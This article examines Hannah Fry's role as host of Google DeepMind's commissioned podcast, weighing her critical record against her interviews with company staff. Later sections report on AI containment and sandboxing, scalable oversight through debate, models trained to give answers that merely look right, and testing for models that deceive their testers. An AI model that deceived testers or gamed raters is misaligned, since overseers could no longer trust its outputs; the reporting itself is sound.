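# Hannah Fry as host of Google DeepMind: The Podcast

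## Fry's career and Hello World, up to 2018

Hannah Fry is a British mathematician, author and broadcaster who has presented *Google DeepMind: The Podcast* since 2019. Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory. It began in London in 2010 as DeepMind. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, another of its research groups, in 2023. The company commissions and pays for the podcast, which covers its own work, and most of Fry's guests are its staff. In January 2025 Fry became Cambridge's first Professor of the Public Understanding of Mathematics, and in 2026 the International Mathematical Union gave her the Leelavati Award, its prize for bringing mathematics to the public.

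Fry completed a doctorate in fluid dynamics at University College London (UCL) in 2011, studying how droplets change shape. In 2012 she became a lecturer at UCL's Centre for Advanced Spatial Analysis, and later a professor there in the mathematics of cities, looking for mathematical patterns in how people behave. She took up stand-up comedy in 2015, gave a TED talk, and went on to present BBC films on the computing pioneer Ada Lovelace, on data and on pandemics. Since February 2016 she has co-presented *Curious Cases* on BBC Radio 4, at first with the geneticist Adam Rutherford. The presenters try to answer listeners' questions with the help of scientists.

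Fry's record helps explain why an AI laboratory would want her as a host. *The Podcast*, Google DeepMind's web page for the series, praises her as an explainer with a "joyful ability to bring maths to life". By the time the podcast began, she had also published *Hello World*, a book about what goes wrong when people hand decisions to software, which is a better guide to what she might ask an AI company.

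### The argument of Hello World

Fry traced the book to a talk she gave in Berlin, which she described in Nautilus' *We Need an FDA For Algorithms*, an interview from the book tour. After the London riots of 2011, she had worked with the Metropolitan Police on a mathematical model of how the disorder spread and how officers could have responded better. When she presented the work in Berlin, she said, the audience "completely tore me apart". They asked how she could justify an algorithm that might one day help to suppress peaceful demonstrations. Fry said she was "kind of ashamed" that the question had never occurred to her. Afterwards she began to notice that the people who make algorithms rarely talk to the people who use them, and that neither group talks much to the people whose lives the software affects.

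Fry defines an algorithm as "simply a series of logical instructions that show how to accomplish a task" (quoted in Publishers Weekly's review of *Hello World*). That definition would include a recipe, but *Hello World* (Fry, 2018) is mostly about software that scores, sorts or advises on people, with chapters on power, data, justice, medicine, cars, crime and art. The Royal Society shortlisted the book for its 2018 science book prize.

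Fry's main claim, which she made on the radio programme Science Friday in *The Algorithms Around Us* (2018), is that people trust machines too much but are also quick to dismiss any machine that makes a mistake and to assume that they know better. Her favourite example of misplaced trust is the 1997 chess match in which IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Computers tell us who to date, who to jail*, an interview with Worrall (2018) for National Geographic, Fry said that Kasparov was still the stronger player and lost because he let the machine intimidate him. This is a guess about Kasparov's state of mind, so it illustrates her claim better than it supports it. The courtroom cases further on are stronger evidence.

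Fry thinks the amount of control people should give an algorithm depends on the task. Software that looks for tiny tumours in biopsy slides has a well-defined job, and researchers can check its answers against hundreds of thousands of examples. If it proves better at prediction than a pathologist ("quite a big if", she told Science Friday), she thinks people should give up some control to it. Diagnosing any patient who walks into a doctor's surgery is far more open-ended, and criminal sentencing involves purposes that prediction doesn't cover.

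Fry's remedy is to design for human weakness from the start. When IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, it displayed its three best answers with a confidence rating for each, so viewers could see how uncertain each answer was. Fry draws the same lesson from driverless cars. One design lets the computer drive and relies on a person to take over in an emergency, but people are bad at paying attention for hours and then responding without warning. In the other, the person drives and the computer, which is good at constant monitoring, steps in when it detects a crash coming.

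Mistakes will still happen, so Fry wants people to be able to appeal. A lorry driver who called in to Science Friday said he had once returned a vehicle with some scratches, which his employer logged as an unreported accident. For years afterwards, nobody would hire him or tell him why. Fry replied that a mark against someone's name takes on an "air of authority" once it is in a computer, and that designers should worry less about perfection and more about redress. The Kara.Reviews reviewer of *Hello World* sums up Fry's ideas as a "cyborg future", in which software improves decisions but people make the final choice and can audit the software. The reviewer also warns that readers who already know the subject will not find much that is new.

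Demming (2018) enjoyed the book but had a harsher complaint in a review for Physics World. Demming thought it read more like an anthology of anecdotes, "anything but information-dense", and noted that failures got more room than successes. The first criticism is fair, because the book is chatty, but the second does not hold for the chapter on justice, which opens with a strong case for algorithms.

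### Risk scores in the courtroom

In *Can an algorithm deliver justice?*, an extract from that chapter, Fry begins with a 2017 study. Researchers used the records of everyone arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, covering about three-quarters of a million bail hearings, to build a model that predicted who would break the terms of their bail. Of the 408,283 defendants whom judges had released, 15.2% failed to appear in court and 25.8% were rearrested. The judges had granted bail to almost half of the people whom the model placed in its riskiest group. Of those, just over 56% missed their court dates and 62.7% committed new crimes. The researchers estimated that courts using the model could jail 41.8% fewer defendants before trial with no rise in crime, though nobody can know what the jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them.

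Fry then discusses the people the software misjudges. A false negative is a dangerous person rated safe, and a false positive is a harmless person rated dangerous. Paul Zilly, convicted in Wisconsin of stealing a lawnmower, came to court in 2013 with a plea deal that his lawyers and the prosecution had accepted. COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years and was right about 70% of the time, rated him at high risk of violent crime. After seeing the score, the judge rejected the deal and sentenced Zilly to two years in state prison instead of one year in county jail.

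Christopher Drew Brooks was 19 when a Virginia court convicted him of statutory rape over consensual sex with a 14-year-old girl. A different tool counted his youth against him, and he got 18 months. If he had been 36, and therefore 22 years older than the girl, the same tool would have recommended no prison. A judge could have noticed the absurdity and overruled the score. Judges often don't, and Richard Berk, a criminologist who builds such tools, told Fry that one reason is that the algorithm offers them "a way to do less work while not being accountable".

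The most contentious problem is fairness between groups. In May 2016, as Nature later recounted, journalists at the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Judges in Broward County, Florida, were using the tool in decisions on pre-trial release. Among people who did not reoffend, it had marked black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The makers of COMPAS answered that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest whatever the defendant's race. Both statements were true, and the invented figures below show how that is possible.

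| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Do not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Flagged as high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of reoffenders caught | 80% | 80% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

The tool's flags are right 80% of the time in both groups, so it treats them alike by its makers' measure. It also flags 80% of reoffenders in each group. But people in group A who will never reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged as people in group B who will never reoffend.

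The cause is the base rate, the share of each group that reoffends. Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool raises more flags there, and a fifth of a larger number is a larger number: 10 wrong flags against 4. Those wrong flags also fall on fewer people, because group A has only 50 non-reoffenders and group B has 80. In general, if *p* is the base rate, *v* the share of flags that are right and *c* the share of reoffenders caught, then

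false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *c*

With *v* and *c* both at 0.8, the last two factors multiply to 0.2. The first factor is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, which gives 20% and 5%. If *v* and *c* are equal across the groups, the gap closes only if the base rates are also equal or the tool's flags are never wrong. Flagging fewer people in group A could close the gap, but to lower that group's rate to 5% with flags still right 80% of the time, the tool could catch only 10 of the 50 reoffenders there, compared with 16 of 20 in group B.

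The Royal Statistical Society's *Algorithms in the justice system* (2018) calls the conflict a "mathematical necessity" and refers readers to Fry's book, among other works, for more. Fenton (2019), in *Hannah Fry's "Hello World" and the Example of Algorithm Bias*, noted that Fry's example, which compares men and women, reaches the right conclusion without calculating the false positive rates, so a careful reader might doubt it. The omission is minor for a popular book, but it leaves out the step that makes the conclusion convincing. Fenton supplied the calculation using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence.

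Fry told Nautilus that the tools have "massive problems", but she is broadly in favour of courts using them. People can adjust a flawed algorithm, but they can't do the same to a judge, who often can't say accurately how he or she reached a decision. Having to choose between two kinds of fairness also makes a society spell out what it values. In her view, that choice lies outside the algorithm.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who appeared with Fry on Science Friday, pointed out that courts' data record rearrests, not new crimes. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in rearrest rates comes from policing. Fry agreed that arrest records carry "centuries of bias and unfairness" into the software, and said that people should sometimes not want technology to mirror society as it is. The workings of COMPAS are also a trade secret,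 so outsiders cannot inspect or adjust the tool. To address this, Fry proposes a regulator, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, that would examine algorithms in private, protect the owners' intellectual property and check that the benefits to society outweigh the harms.

### DeepMind, patient records and company claims

Under a September 2015 agreement, the Royal Free hospital trust in London let DeepMind process about 1.6 million partial patient records, with information that identified the patients, according to Inside Privacy's *UK Hospital DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection Law*. The purpose was to test Streams, an app that warns clinicians of acute kidney injury. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, found that the trust had not adequately informed patients. The regulator later wrote in *Google DeepMind and class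 action lawsuit* that the trust had shared "vast amounts of sensitive health information" without people's knowledge or consent.

The Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust maintained that it had kept control of the data throughout, that DeepMind had done no AI research on them, and that no Google service had received them. DeepMind's reply, *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned* (Suleyman and King, 2017), stressed the preventable hospital deaths that the app was meant to reduce. These responses do not refute the finding about what patients knew, but they do narrow the charge. The ruling concerned consent and information, and nobody showed that Google had mined the records for its own products.

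Fry's public comments in 2018 touched on the issues in this case but didn't mention it by name. She told Worrall that nothing is more private than medical data, that all these algorithms need huge amounts of it, and that the open question is who owns it. She was blunter about Google, DeepMind's parent company, telling Nautilus that she preferred Apple's products because Google "totally own your pictures" and can use them for its own experiments. That overstates Google's legal rights, since users keep ownership under its terms and grant it a licence, but the remark doesn't suggest she was trying to win the company's favour. DeepMind does not come up in her conversations with Worrall, Nautilus or Science Friday, so they give no direct evidence of her opinion of it.

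Fry wanted evidence from companies that made large claims. When Babylon, a British health app, made headlines by claiming to match human doctors, she said she would hold off celebrating until the work had been peer reviewed. For *Hello World*, she interviewed the chief executive of a firm that claimed its neural network could find the single word to change in a film script to raise the box office takings. When she pressed him for evidence, he told her about a film star who had lost a part because of the algorithm. She pointed out that this proved only that people believed the algorithm. He shrugged and said he was not "performing an academic exercise".

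The podcast would take Fry beyond software that scores defendants or analyses pathology slides. Its guests often discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with the breadth of human cognitive abilities, though their definitions differ. They also discuss alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend. Firm evidence on either subject is harder to find than box office figures, and this time the company Fry is questioning is also paying for the programme.

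A listener can judge how much Fry challenges a guest in any episode by checking whether she raises a problem, cites contrary evidence or the guest's own words, presses after the first answer, and questions the company's conduct.

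## The documentary series of 2019 and 2022

DeepMind launched its podcast in August 2019. In the launch post, *Welcome to the DeepMind podcast*, Fildes and Christie (2019) explained that people at science festivals and talks kept asking the company's staff what AI was, whether it was safe and how to get involved. Many AI podcasts already served technical listeners, so this one was meant for curious people with no technical background. Fildes and Christie thought the public heard plenty about what AI might lead to but "surprisingly little about how AI research is done", and they made researchers' daily work their starting point.

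DeepMind and Fry spent 12 months choosing topics together. They hoped to convey "the excitement of AI research" and to highlight some of the problems that "the whole field is wrestling with". *DeepMind: The Podcast returns for Season 2* (Fildes, Yousif and colleagues, 2022) again referred to ethical questions that "the whole field" faced. Listeners who took the company at its word would have expected an enthusiastic series that discussed risk in general, rather than an inquiry into DeepMind.

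Most of the guests were DeepMind's own staff. Fildes and Christie called this "a practical decision" that made it easier to record interviews and test ideas, and they invited listeners to say whether the series should look outside the company for guests. Their explanation is plausible, since this was the company's first podcast and the researchers were in the building.

### Production and editorial control

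Whistledown, an outside production company, made the 2019 series and lists Google as the client. David Prest edited it, Louisa Field was senior producer, and Amy Racs and Dan Hardoon were producers. Eleni Shaw composed the music with help from WaveNet, DeepMind's audio-generating system. Prest and Hardoon returned for 2022, according to Google DeepMind's credits for the two series. The episode notes for both series include the line "Commissioned by DeepMind". Google DeepMind's credits for later episodes list Emma Yousif, who had co-written the announcement of the second series, as "Commissioner & Producer".

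In its announcements and credits, DeepMind did not state Fry's fee, who approved the final edit, whether staff could ask for cuts, or whether Fry could refuse them. Fildes and Christie thanked Fry, the contributors and the producers for helping to "craft our initial idea into the final programmes". This indicates that the idea was the company's and that other people shaped it, but not who had final control.

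Each 2019 episode ran for about half an hour. Fry visited the robotics laboratory, where mechanical arms were learning to pick up plastic bricks, and played the video game StarCraft II. She talked to several people per episode and joined the recordings together with narration. A narrator who doubts a claim can think about it afterwards, ask somebody else, and write a line to go before or after the clip, while the host of a single studio conversation has to object on the spot or let it go. The guest can't answer the narrator's line, so the narrator has a good deal of power over what listeners make of a claim. Fry used that power quite differently in 2019 and 2022.

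### The first Hassabis interview

The 2019 series ended with an interview with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive. Much of DeepMind's transcript, *Demis Hassabis: The interview*, is biographical. Hassabis describes getting a billionaire's attention at a party by explaining that the tension between bishop and knight makes chess a great game. This got him a half-hour pitch the next day, and Fry jokes that raising money is simple if you spend a year studying a billionaire's interests.

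Fry was good at getting Hassabis to be concrete. When he mentioned a working list of a dozen or more scientific problems that AI might solve, she asked for it. He laughed and said he couldn't. She pressed him for "some of the list", and he named cheap, clean energy, which would make it affordable to desalinate seawater and so relieve water shortages. He was, however, happy to discuss this subject.

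She also asked what he meant by AGI and how he would know when he had built it. Hassabis said there was no agreed definition, but he defined it as a system that can do pretty much the full range of human cognitive tasks at least as well as people can. He would look for natural conversation, a grasp of abstract concepts and a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, all of which he thought were far off.

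Fry did not challenge Hassabis's broadest claim: "Whatever your question, the answer is AI." He admitted that this was a little flippant but argued that it must be true in the limit, because human intelligence had produced everything around them. Fry could have answered with her view that criminal sentencing is about more than prediction, but in the finished programme she moves on to the definition of AGI.

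In the interview, Fry pressed Hassabis on misuse, suggesting that however careful DeepMind was, it couldn't stop somebody else from "mucking it up for everyone". Hassabis replied that DeepMind had ruled out military and surveillance work, but that bad actors might use the algorithms it published. He hoped for regulation, mathematical proofs about how to limit a system, and tools to examine artificial neural networks the way scanners examine brains. He wanted AI researchers to learn from biologists, who had spent decades agreeing rules with regulators on work such as synthetic viruses.

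He added that the field would have to consider whether the free exchange of ideas was still acceptable when its applications might be dangerous. This was in tension with what he had told Fry earlier in the programme, when he said that DeepMind had "always published everything we've done" and defended this as the right way to do science. Fry next asked where DeepMind stood in the technology industry on ethics and safety, and whether others were following its lead. She did not quote his earlier answer back to him or ask what DeepMind would now hold back.

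That question was partly leading, and Hassabis accepted the compliment in it. He listed the Partnership on AI, an industry body that DeepMind had helped to create, along with grants to academics and regular talks with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He added that the company was doing "a lot of things behind the scenes", and Fry didn't ask what they were. He then argued that DeepMind needed its technical lead because nobody would listen to a group on ethics if it was not near the forefront. That argument gives every laboratory that worries about AI a reason to build it faster, an objection Fry did not raise.

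Fry then came closest to asking about the company's own conduct when she asked whether DeepMind needed the public's trust, or whether it could "kind of do it without them". Hassabis said public discussion was critical and that society should decide how people use the technology and share its benefits. He gave the podcast as an example of the company's efforts to engage people. Fry did not mention the Royal Free patient records or Google's ownership of DeepMind, the most obvious evidence about whether the company had earned the public's trust.

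Fry ended her narration by telling listeners that she was "normally quite skeptical" and that one of her favourite hobbies was rolling her eyes at futurists. After 12 months of "hanging around here", though, she had decided to "join Demis in being optimistic about the future". Her main reason was that problems which had seemed out of reach a few years earlier were being solved one by one. That is evidence that the technology works, but it has little bearing on whether companies and governments will use it well, a worry she had raised with Hassabis a few minutes earlier.

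### Harder questions in 2022

The second series had nine episodes and drew on more than 30 interviews, covering subjects that included protein structures, weather forecasts and Liverpool Football Club. In *The road to AGI* (2022), Fry talked to Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, who said he had always put the chance of AGI by around 2030 at about 50-50. She also talked to David Silver, who had co-written the paper *Reward is Enough* and thought that reinforcement learning alone could lead to AGI. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, such as points in a game.

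This time Fry raised a doubt in the narration, saying that "not everyone at DeepMind is convinced." She played a clip of Raia Hadsell, the company's director of robotics, who found it hard to imagine a single reward so all-consuming that it would drive a system to learn everything else. Fry then put the objection to Silver. *DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI* (2022), a set of quotations that a listener posted on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, includes the passage.

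Silver thought it "slightly off the mark". In his view, almost any reward would do if the environment was complex enough, because a system trying to maximise it would have to develop impressive abilities. Some AIs might try to control satellites and others to sail boats or win at chess, each with its own kind of intelligence. Later in the episode he conceded that this was a hypothesis he couldn't guarantee.

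Fry's questioning here is better than in most of the 2019 interview. She raised a real difficulty, backed it with the view of an expert who disagreed, and got an answer that made clear where the disagreement lay. But the dispute was a technical one between two employees, and nothing in it was awkward for DeepMind.

If almost any goal can produce a powerful intelligence, as Silver's answer suggested, that intelligence could have a goal people can't live with. The LessWrong poster worried that Silver "wasn't at all thinking about the risk from misaligned AI". That seems harsh, because Fry had asked him how intelligence arises, not which goals are safe. The excerpts contain no follow-up from her about safety, but they skip several minutes of the programme at that point, so she may have asked.

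Fry asked her best question in the last episode, "The promise of AI", when she interviewed Hassabis again. He told her he wouldn't be surprised if AGI arrived in the next decade or two. When she asked what worried him, he said what humans would do with AI on the way there. She asked if society was ready for AGI, and he said not yet. Fry then drew on his answers about the timescale and society's readiness to ask whether DeepMind had "a responsibility to hit pause at any point".

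Hassabis thought that as systems approached a grey zone short of AGI, the best course might be to stop improving their performance and study them in minute detail, perhaps even proving their limits mathematically. He imagined the world's best scientists coming together to do this, like the superheroes in *Avengers*, and had already talked to the mathematician Terence Tao about it.

The answer commits DeepMind to nothing. One listener who commented on *Excerpts on AGI* asked whether Hassabis meant a worldwide pause or only one at DeepMind, how he could be sure the warning signs would come early enough, and why the scientists shouldn't start at once if AGI might be less than a decade away. Another doubted that the decision would be his, since Google's executives could overrule him once serious money was at stake. This was a guess about Google's behaviour, but Fry did assume in her question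 that DeepMind was free to stop.

### Bias, medicine and the missing critics

Fry knew the subject of "AI for everyone" (2019) better than that of any other episode in the series. The reading list that Google DeepMind published with it includes her book *Hello World*, ProPublica's investigation of risk scores in criminal sentencing, and a spoken-word piece by Joy Buolamwini about AI systems that fail to recognise prominent black women. All four of the episode's guests worked for DeepMind.

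The mathematician Vanessa Rivera-Quinones wrote the fullest written account of the episode, *Diving into the DeepMind podcast* (2019), published by the American Mathematical Society. She reports that Verity Harding, who co-led DeepMind's ethics group, warned that people might use AI in ways its makers did not intend. William Isaac, a research scientist at the company, said that algorithms are not necessarily more objective than humans. He and a colleague, Silvia Chiappa, explained how hard it is to define and measure fairness, the difficulty at the centre of the sentencing dispute. Rivera-Quinones summarised the guests' answers but not Fry's questions, so her account does not show how hard Fry pressed them.

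Pearse Keane, an eye specialist at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, appeared in "Out of the lab" (2019). He described the growing number of patients and the need to quickly and accurately diagnose conditions such as age-related macular degeneration, which can cause blindness. Keane came from outside the company but was not an independent judge of its work. In Response-ability.tech's *Pearse Keane*, an interview for a technology conference, he explained how he came to collaborate with DeepMind on detecting macular degeneration. The podcast episode also covered protein folding and the energy that data centres use. Google DeepMind wrote in its description that the episode would cover "important obstacles" to using AI safely and fairly, but did not include what Fry asked about them.

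Keane is the only outsider in the guest lists for six of the eight 2019 episodes. The 2022 series returned to the ethical questions with an episode on language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, and another on racial and gender bias and the misuse of AI. The notes to DeepMind's *Speaking of intelligence* and *Fair for all* (2022) name five guests each, all from the company. The further reading included ProPublica's reporters and Buolamwini, who had done some of the best-known work on biased software, but none of these guest lists includes an outside critic who could dispute what DeepMind's staff said about that work.

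### Reception

The early reviews were friendly but rather slight. Rivera-Quinones enjoyed the analogies between AI and human experience and thought the series was "a great way to make AI research more accessible". Freethought Blogs' *New podcast recommendation* (2019) praised the "always-brilliant Hannah Fry" and reprinted DeepMind's description of the show. It also said the podcast was made "in collaboration with" DeepMind, which understates the company's role, since DeepMind commissioned it. Neither review considered how that might have affected the series.

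Neither called the series promotion, but it partly was, by DeepMind's own account of its aims. On the company's page for the podcast, Hassabis hoped it would give people a better understanding of AI and a feeling for "just how exhilarating an endeavour it is". The series also included the robotics director's doubts about a colleague's theory and a question to the chief executive about whether he should stop, which an advertisement would be unlikely to broadcast.

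DeepMind emphasized the show's reception more than reviewers did. In the text for its trailer, DeepMind called the first series "award-nominated" and noted that Apple Podcasts had picked it as "New and Noteworthy". Google DeepMind later promoted the podcast as "award-winning", but it did not name the award in either place.

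## The interviews on hype, safety and regulation, 2024 to November 2025

The podcast returned on 14 August 2024 after more than two years away. By then ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation, and DeepMind had started making Gemini, the family of models that Google sells in competition with OpenAI and other laboratories. Fry's questions to guests about what AI could and couldn't do were now also questions about a product Google was selling.

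In the new format, Fry usually interviewed a single guest on camera for YouTube, and the 13 episodes of 2024 ran from 38 to 54 minutes. Rami Tzabar of TellTale Studios took over as editor, according to Google DeepMind's credits. The interviews left much less room for the narration Fry had used in 2022 to bring in a dissenting colleague. In the episode with Iason Gabriel, a researcher on the company's ethics team, her closing reflections last little more than a minute.

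Nearly all the guests still worked for Google. The exceptions in 2024 were the Nobel laureates Paul Nurse and Jennifer Doudna, who answered audience questions at a science forum. In 2025 the series also featured the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs and the driverless car company Waymo, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns both.

By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind was promising listeners "No hype. No spin, just compelling discussions and grand scientific ambition." Its earlier description of the podcast made no such promise and included questions such as "How do you create safe and capable models?" The new wording is hard to take at face value because the company hypes itself one sentence earlier, calling itself "the world-leading research lab" and offering to uncover "the extraordinary ways AI is transforming our world". The interviews are a better test of whether the podcast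 avoids hype and spin.

### Hassabis on hype

The first interview was *Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis*, which has had about 200,000 views on YouTube. The title refers to Hassabis's surprise at how much chatbots learn about the physical world from language.

Hassabis told Fry that AI was overhyped in the near term and underrated in the long term, as The Decoder reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis says AI is both overhyped and underhyped*. He blamed the hype on start-ups that claimed abilities their products didn't have and on venture capitalists chasing "crazy ideas". He said people underrated AGI, which he wouldn't be surprised to see within a decade.

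He may well have been right about both, but the position also suited him. He was complaining about other people's hype, and the technology he thought people undervalued was the one his company was trying to build. Google had hyped its own AI too. In December 2023 it launched Gemini with a video in which the model seemed to respond to speech and live action, but it later acknowledged that it had used still images and typed prompts.

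Hassabis was more candid about the technology. He said current AI didn't work as a digital assistant, and he expected the next generation to be agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. DeepMind hoped to build them by combining Gemini with the planning methods of AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go. Nobody knew how to design a system that could invent a game like Go rather than play it. He said the Gemini project was only a year old, that "our trajectory is very good", and that by his next conversation with Fry it should "hopefully be right at the forefront". He was promoting Gemini, but also conceding that it was not at the forefront yet.

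### Openness, containment and oversight

In 2019 Hassabis had wondered whether the free exchange of ideas could last. Five years later he still thought openness was almost always good, but he made an exception for technology that could do serious harm in the wrong hands, including AGI. A company can cut off a customer who misuses a model running on the company's servers, but it cannot take back a model it has released for anyone to download. Hassabis called such a release "a one-way door". He thought open release was fine for the moment but would become dangerous in two to four years, or once systems were more agentic. Laboratories might then openly release only models about a year behind the best, as DeepMind was more or less doing with Gemma, its family of downloadable models.

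A fixed delay gives defenders time to prepare, but it is a crude safeguard. The danger depends on what a model can do, and in a fast-moving field last year's model may be able to do a lot.

They then discussed whether an AGI could be contained, and Hassabis said that nobody knew how. He thought ordinary security and sandboxing, which means running a program in a sealed-off environment, should be enough for intermediate systems, but he did not expect them to hold a system smarter than the people containing it. He trusted that "when that time comes we'll have better ideas", perhaps including AI tools that monitor the next generation of AI. They moved on to regulation after less than 80 seconds. Fry could have spent much longer on the problem, given that Hassabis runs a leading laboratory and expected to build an AGI within a decade.

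His suggestion about AI tools is close to what researchers call scalable oversight, using AI to help people check AI. Developers commonly train chatbots by having people rate the answers, which works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. If the answer is a thousand lines of code, they may reward whatever looks right, which teaches the model to produce answers that look right whether or not they are. In one proposed remedy, two models argue opposite sides and a person judges the debate, on the theory that a flaw is easier to spot once someone has pointed it out.

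A month before the podcast returned, DeepMind researchers had published a test of this idea, with weaker AI models standing in for the human judges. The judges did better after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. They also did clearly better with a debate than with no help when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see. Results on other tasks were mixed, so debate is still some way from being a reliable method for supervising an AGI.

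Two weeks later, Fry devoted an episode to safety, interviewing Anca Dragan, who then led the company's work on AI safety and alignment. The questions in Google DeepMind's *AI Safety...Ok Doomer* (2024) included how to prevent existential threats and why alignment matters. "Doomer" is a mocking name for somebody who expects AI to destroy humanity, which makes it an odd choice for the title of an interview with the company's head of AI safety. At 38 minutes, the episode was the shortest of the year.

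The company recommended two documents to listeners as further reading. One was a paper on testing Gemini models for dangerous capabilities such as deception and hacking, which found some early warning signs but no strong capabilities. The other, published in May 2024, introduced the Frontier Safety Framework, DeepMind's plan for handling more dangerous models.

The framework sets what the company calls critical capability levels, the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm without added safeguards, for example by giving a non-expert significant help in developing a known biological weapon. The first version covered biological threats, cyberattacks, autonomy and AI research. DeepMind planned to test its models regularly, with alerts that would trigger before a model reached a critical level. It would then tighten security to prevent theft of the model and restrict what users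 could do with it. A third version, published in September 2025, added a level for models that could be used to manipulate people on a large scale.

The framework also partly answers Fry's 2022 question about a pause. If a model set off an alarm before the safeguards were ready, the company would either pause further deployment or development, or adopt additional measures such as more precise tests. That is more specific than Hassabis's answer about assembling the world's best scientists, but it still leaves DeepMind to set the levels, run the tests and choose between pausing and taking other measures.

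One listener who published detailed notes on the Hassabis interview thought Hassabis "continues to seem reasonable" but was "somewhat disappointed that he said little about risks and safety plans". The complaint is fair, because Hassabis said that misuse by people and an AI "going off the rails" needed different solutions but didn't elaborate on them.

### Gabriel on AI assistants

In November 2024 Fry interviewed Iason Gabriel, who had taught moral and political philosophy at Oxford before he joined DeepMind. They discussed a long paper on AI assistants that he had written with Arianna Manzini, Geoff Keeling and many others. The group had spent almost two years asking specialists in fields such as privacy, economics and safety what their subject would look like in a world with "a million or a billion agents". Google later published part of the conversation as *Thinking through the ethics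 of AI assistants with Iason Gabriel* (2025) in a newsletter for its office software customers.

Fry asked whether people should think of their AI as though it were human. Gabriel thought that natural speech was helpful but that users must not forget what they were talking to. He also thought an AI should never pretend to be a person. He said there was "a lot of evidence" that AI companions could be good for people. When Fry asked "In what way?", he said users reported better mental health, and better conversations with other people because they could rehearse them first.

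In the printed version, Fry then moves on. People who keep using an AI companion are likely to enjoy it, so their reports cannot show how it affects everyone else. The caution she showed about Babylon's health app in 2018 would have been useful here.

Her best question was about competition. She said people want to buy the driverless car that will save *their* life, and will likewise want the assistant that gives them the advantage. Gabriel replied that assistants needn't compete in a chaotic market, and that a coordinated system might serve everyone better. It might, but Fry's point was about incentives. If most assistants cooperate, one that quietly puts its owner first can do very well, so a company has a reason to sell it. Google's text ends with Gabriel's reply, but the full episode has about three minutes on coordinated systems, so Fry may have pursued the point there.

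Google, itself an AI developer, cut the interview for length in its newsletter, which opened with a list of its new AI products. Some of the cuts are telling. The newsletter leaves out several minutes on deception and a discussion of "agentic inequality", the gap between people with powerful assistants and people without, both of which appear in the timings for Google DeepMind's *The Ethics of AI Assistants with Iason Gabriel*. It also leaves out Gabriel's account of alignment, which involves four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it unduly favours one of them at the expense of another. For example, it could help its user to cheat a stranger, or steer the user towards whatever earns its developer money.

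### Regulation

Hassabis told Fry that regulation had to be "nimble and light-footed". He said that rules written five years earlier would have targeted something quite different from generative AI, and that in another five years the greatest risks might come from agents. He would begin by updating existing rules in areas such as health and transport, while governments learned to test the most advanced systems. Regulating those systems might make sense "in a couple years time", he said.

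He most wanted to test for deception, because a model that can deceive its testers makes every other test unreliable. This doesn't fit easily with the rest of his answer, since a medical regulator can examine software that looks for tumours but has no particular reason to check whether a general-purpose model is deceiving its testers.

The listener who took notes called Hassabis's position "sit tight and assess" and thought governments could do more immediately by licensing large training runs, preparing ways to order a pause, and making laboratories more open about dangerous capabilities. Hassabis's point about the pace of change is a stronger argument against detailed technical rules than against a duty to disclose test results, which would apply to whatever the laboratories built next. In June 2026, nearly two years after the interview, Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported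 that Hassabis worried about a "race to the bottom" among laboratories and was calling for "smart regulation" that was "fleet-footed".

On 5 December 2024, in the 53-minute episode *The Balancing Act*, Fry interviewed Nicklas Lundblad, Google DeepMind's director of public policy, about regulation. They discussed what it should look like, whether governments could adopt it "without stifling innovation", and whether governments' current plans were heading in the right direction. Lundblad argued for adaptable, evidence-based rules focused on reducing harm.

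That approach suits harms that happen often enough to count, such as fraud or biased decisions, much better than a rare catastrophe, where the evidence may arrive too late to help. In 2018, Fry's own model for a regulator was an agency that approves drugs before they go on sale.

According to *Nicklas Lundblad*, a conference biography from Impact CEE, he focused on "building a mandate for solving intelligence", so his job at DeepMind was to win political support for its work. The further reading for the episode consisted of Google's AI principles, Google's announcement of an industry body it had founded with three other AI companies, and the Gabriel interview. It included no laws or work by critics.

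### The case for interviewing the staff

A company has good reasons to put its own safety and policy people on the air. They know things that outsiders don't, and few broadcasters would give a policy director most of an hour. Fry also makes them explain their ideas to people who have never heard of alignment. She opened her interview with Gabriel by asking what he meant by an AI assistant.

Access is the weaker part of this argument, because the same people also give interviews to outsiders. Tech Policy Press interviewed Gabriel for *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants* together with Shannon Vallor, a co-author of the paper who works at the University of Edinburgh and so doesn't answer to Google. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for people interested in AI risk, interviewed Rohin Shah, DeepMind's head of AGI safety and alignment. Shah's account helps explain why safety work is hard inside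 a company with a product to ship. He said that Gemini has to satisfy perhaps 100 constraints at once, and that a change meant to make it safer can have "random downstream knock-on effects" on the others.

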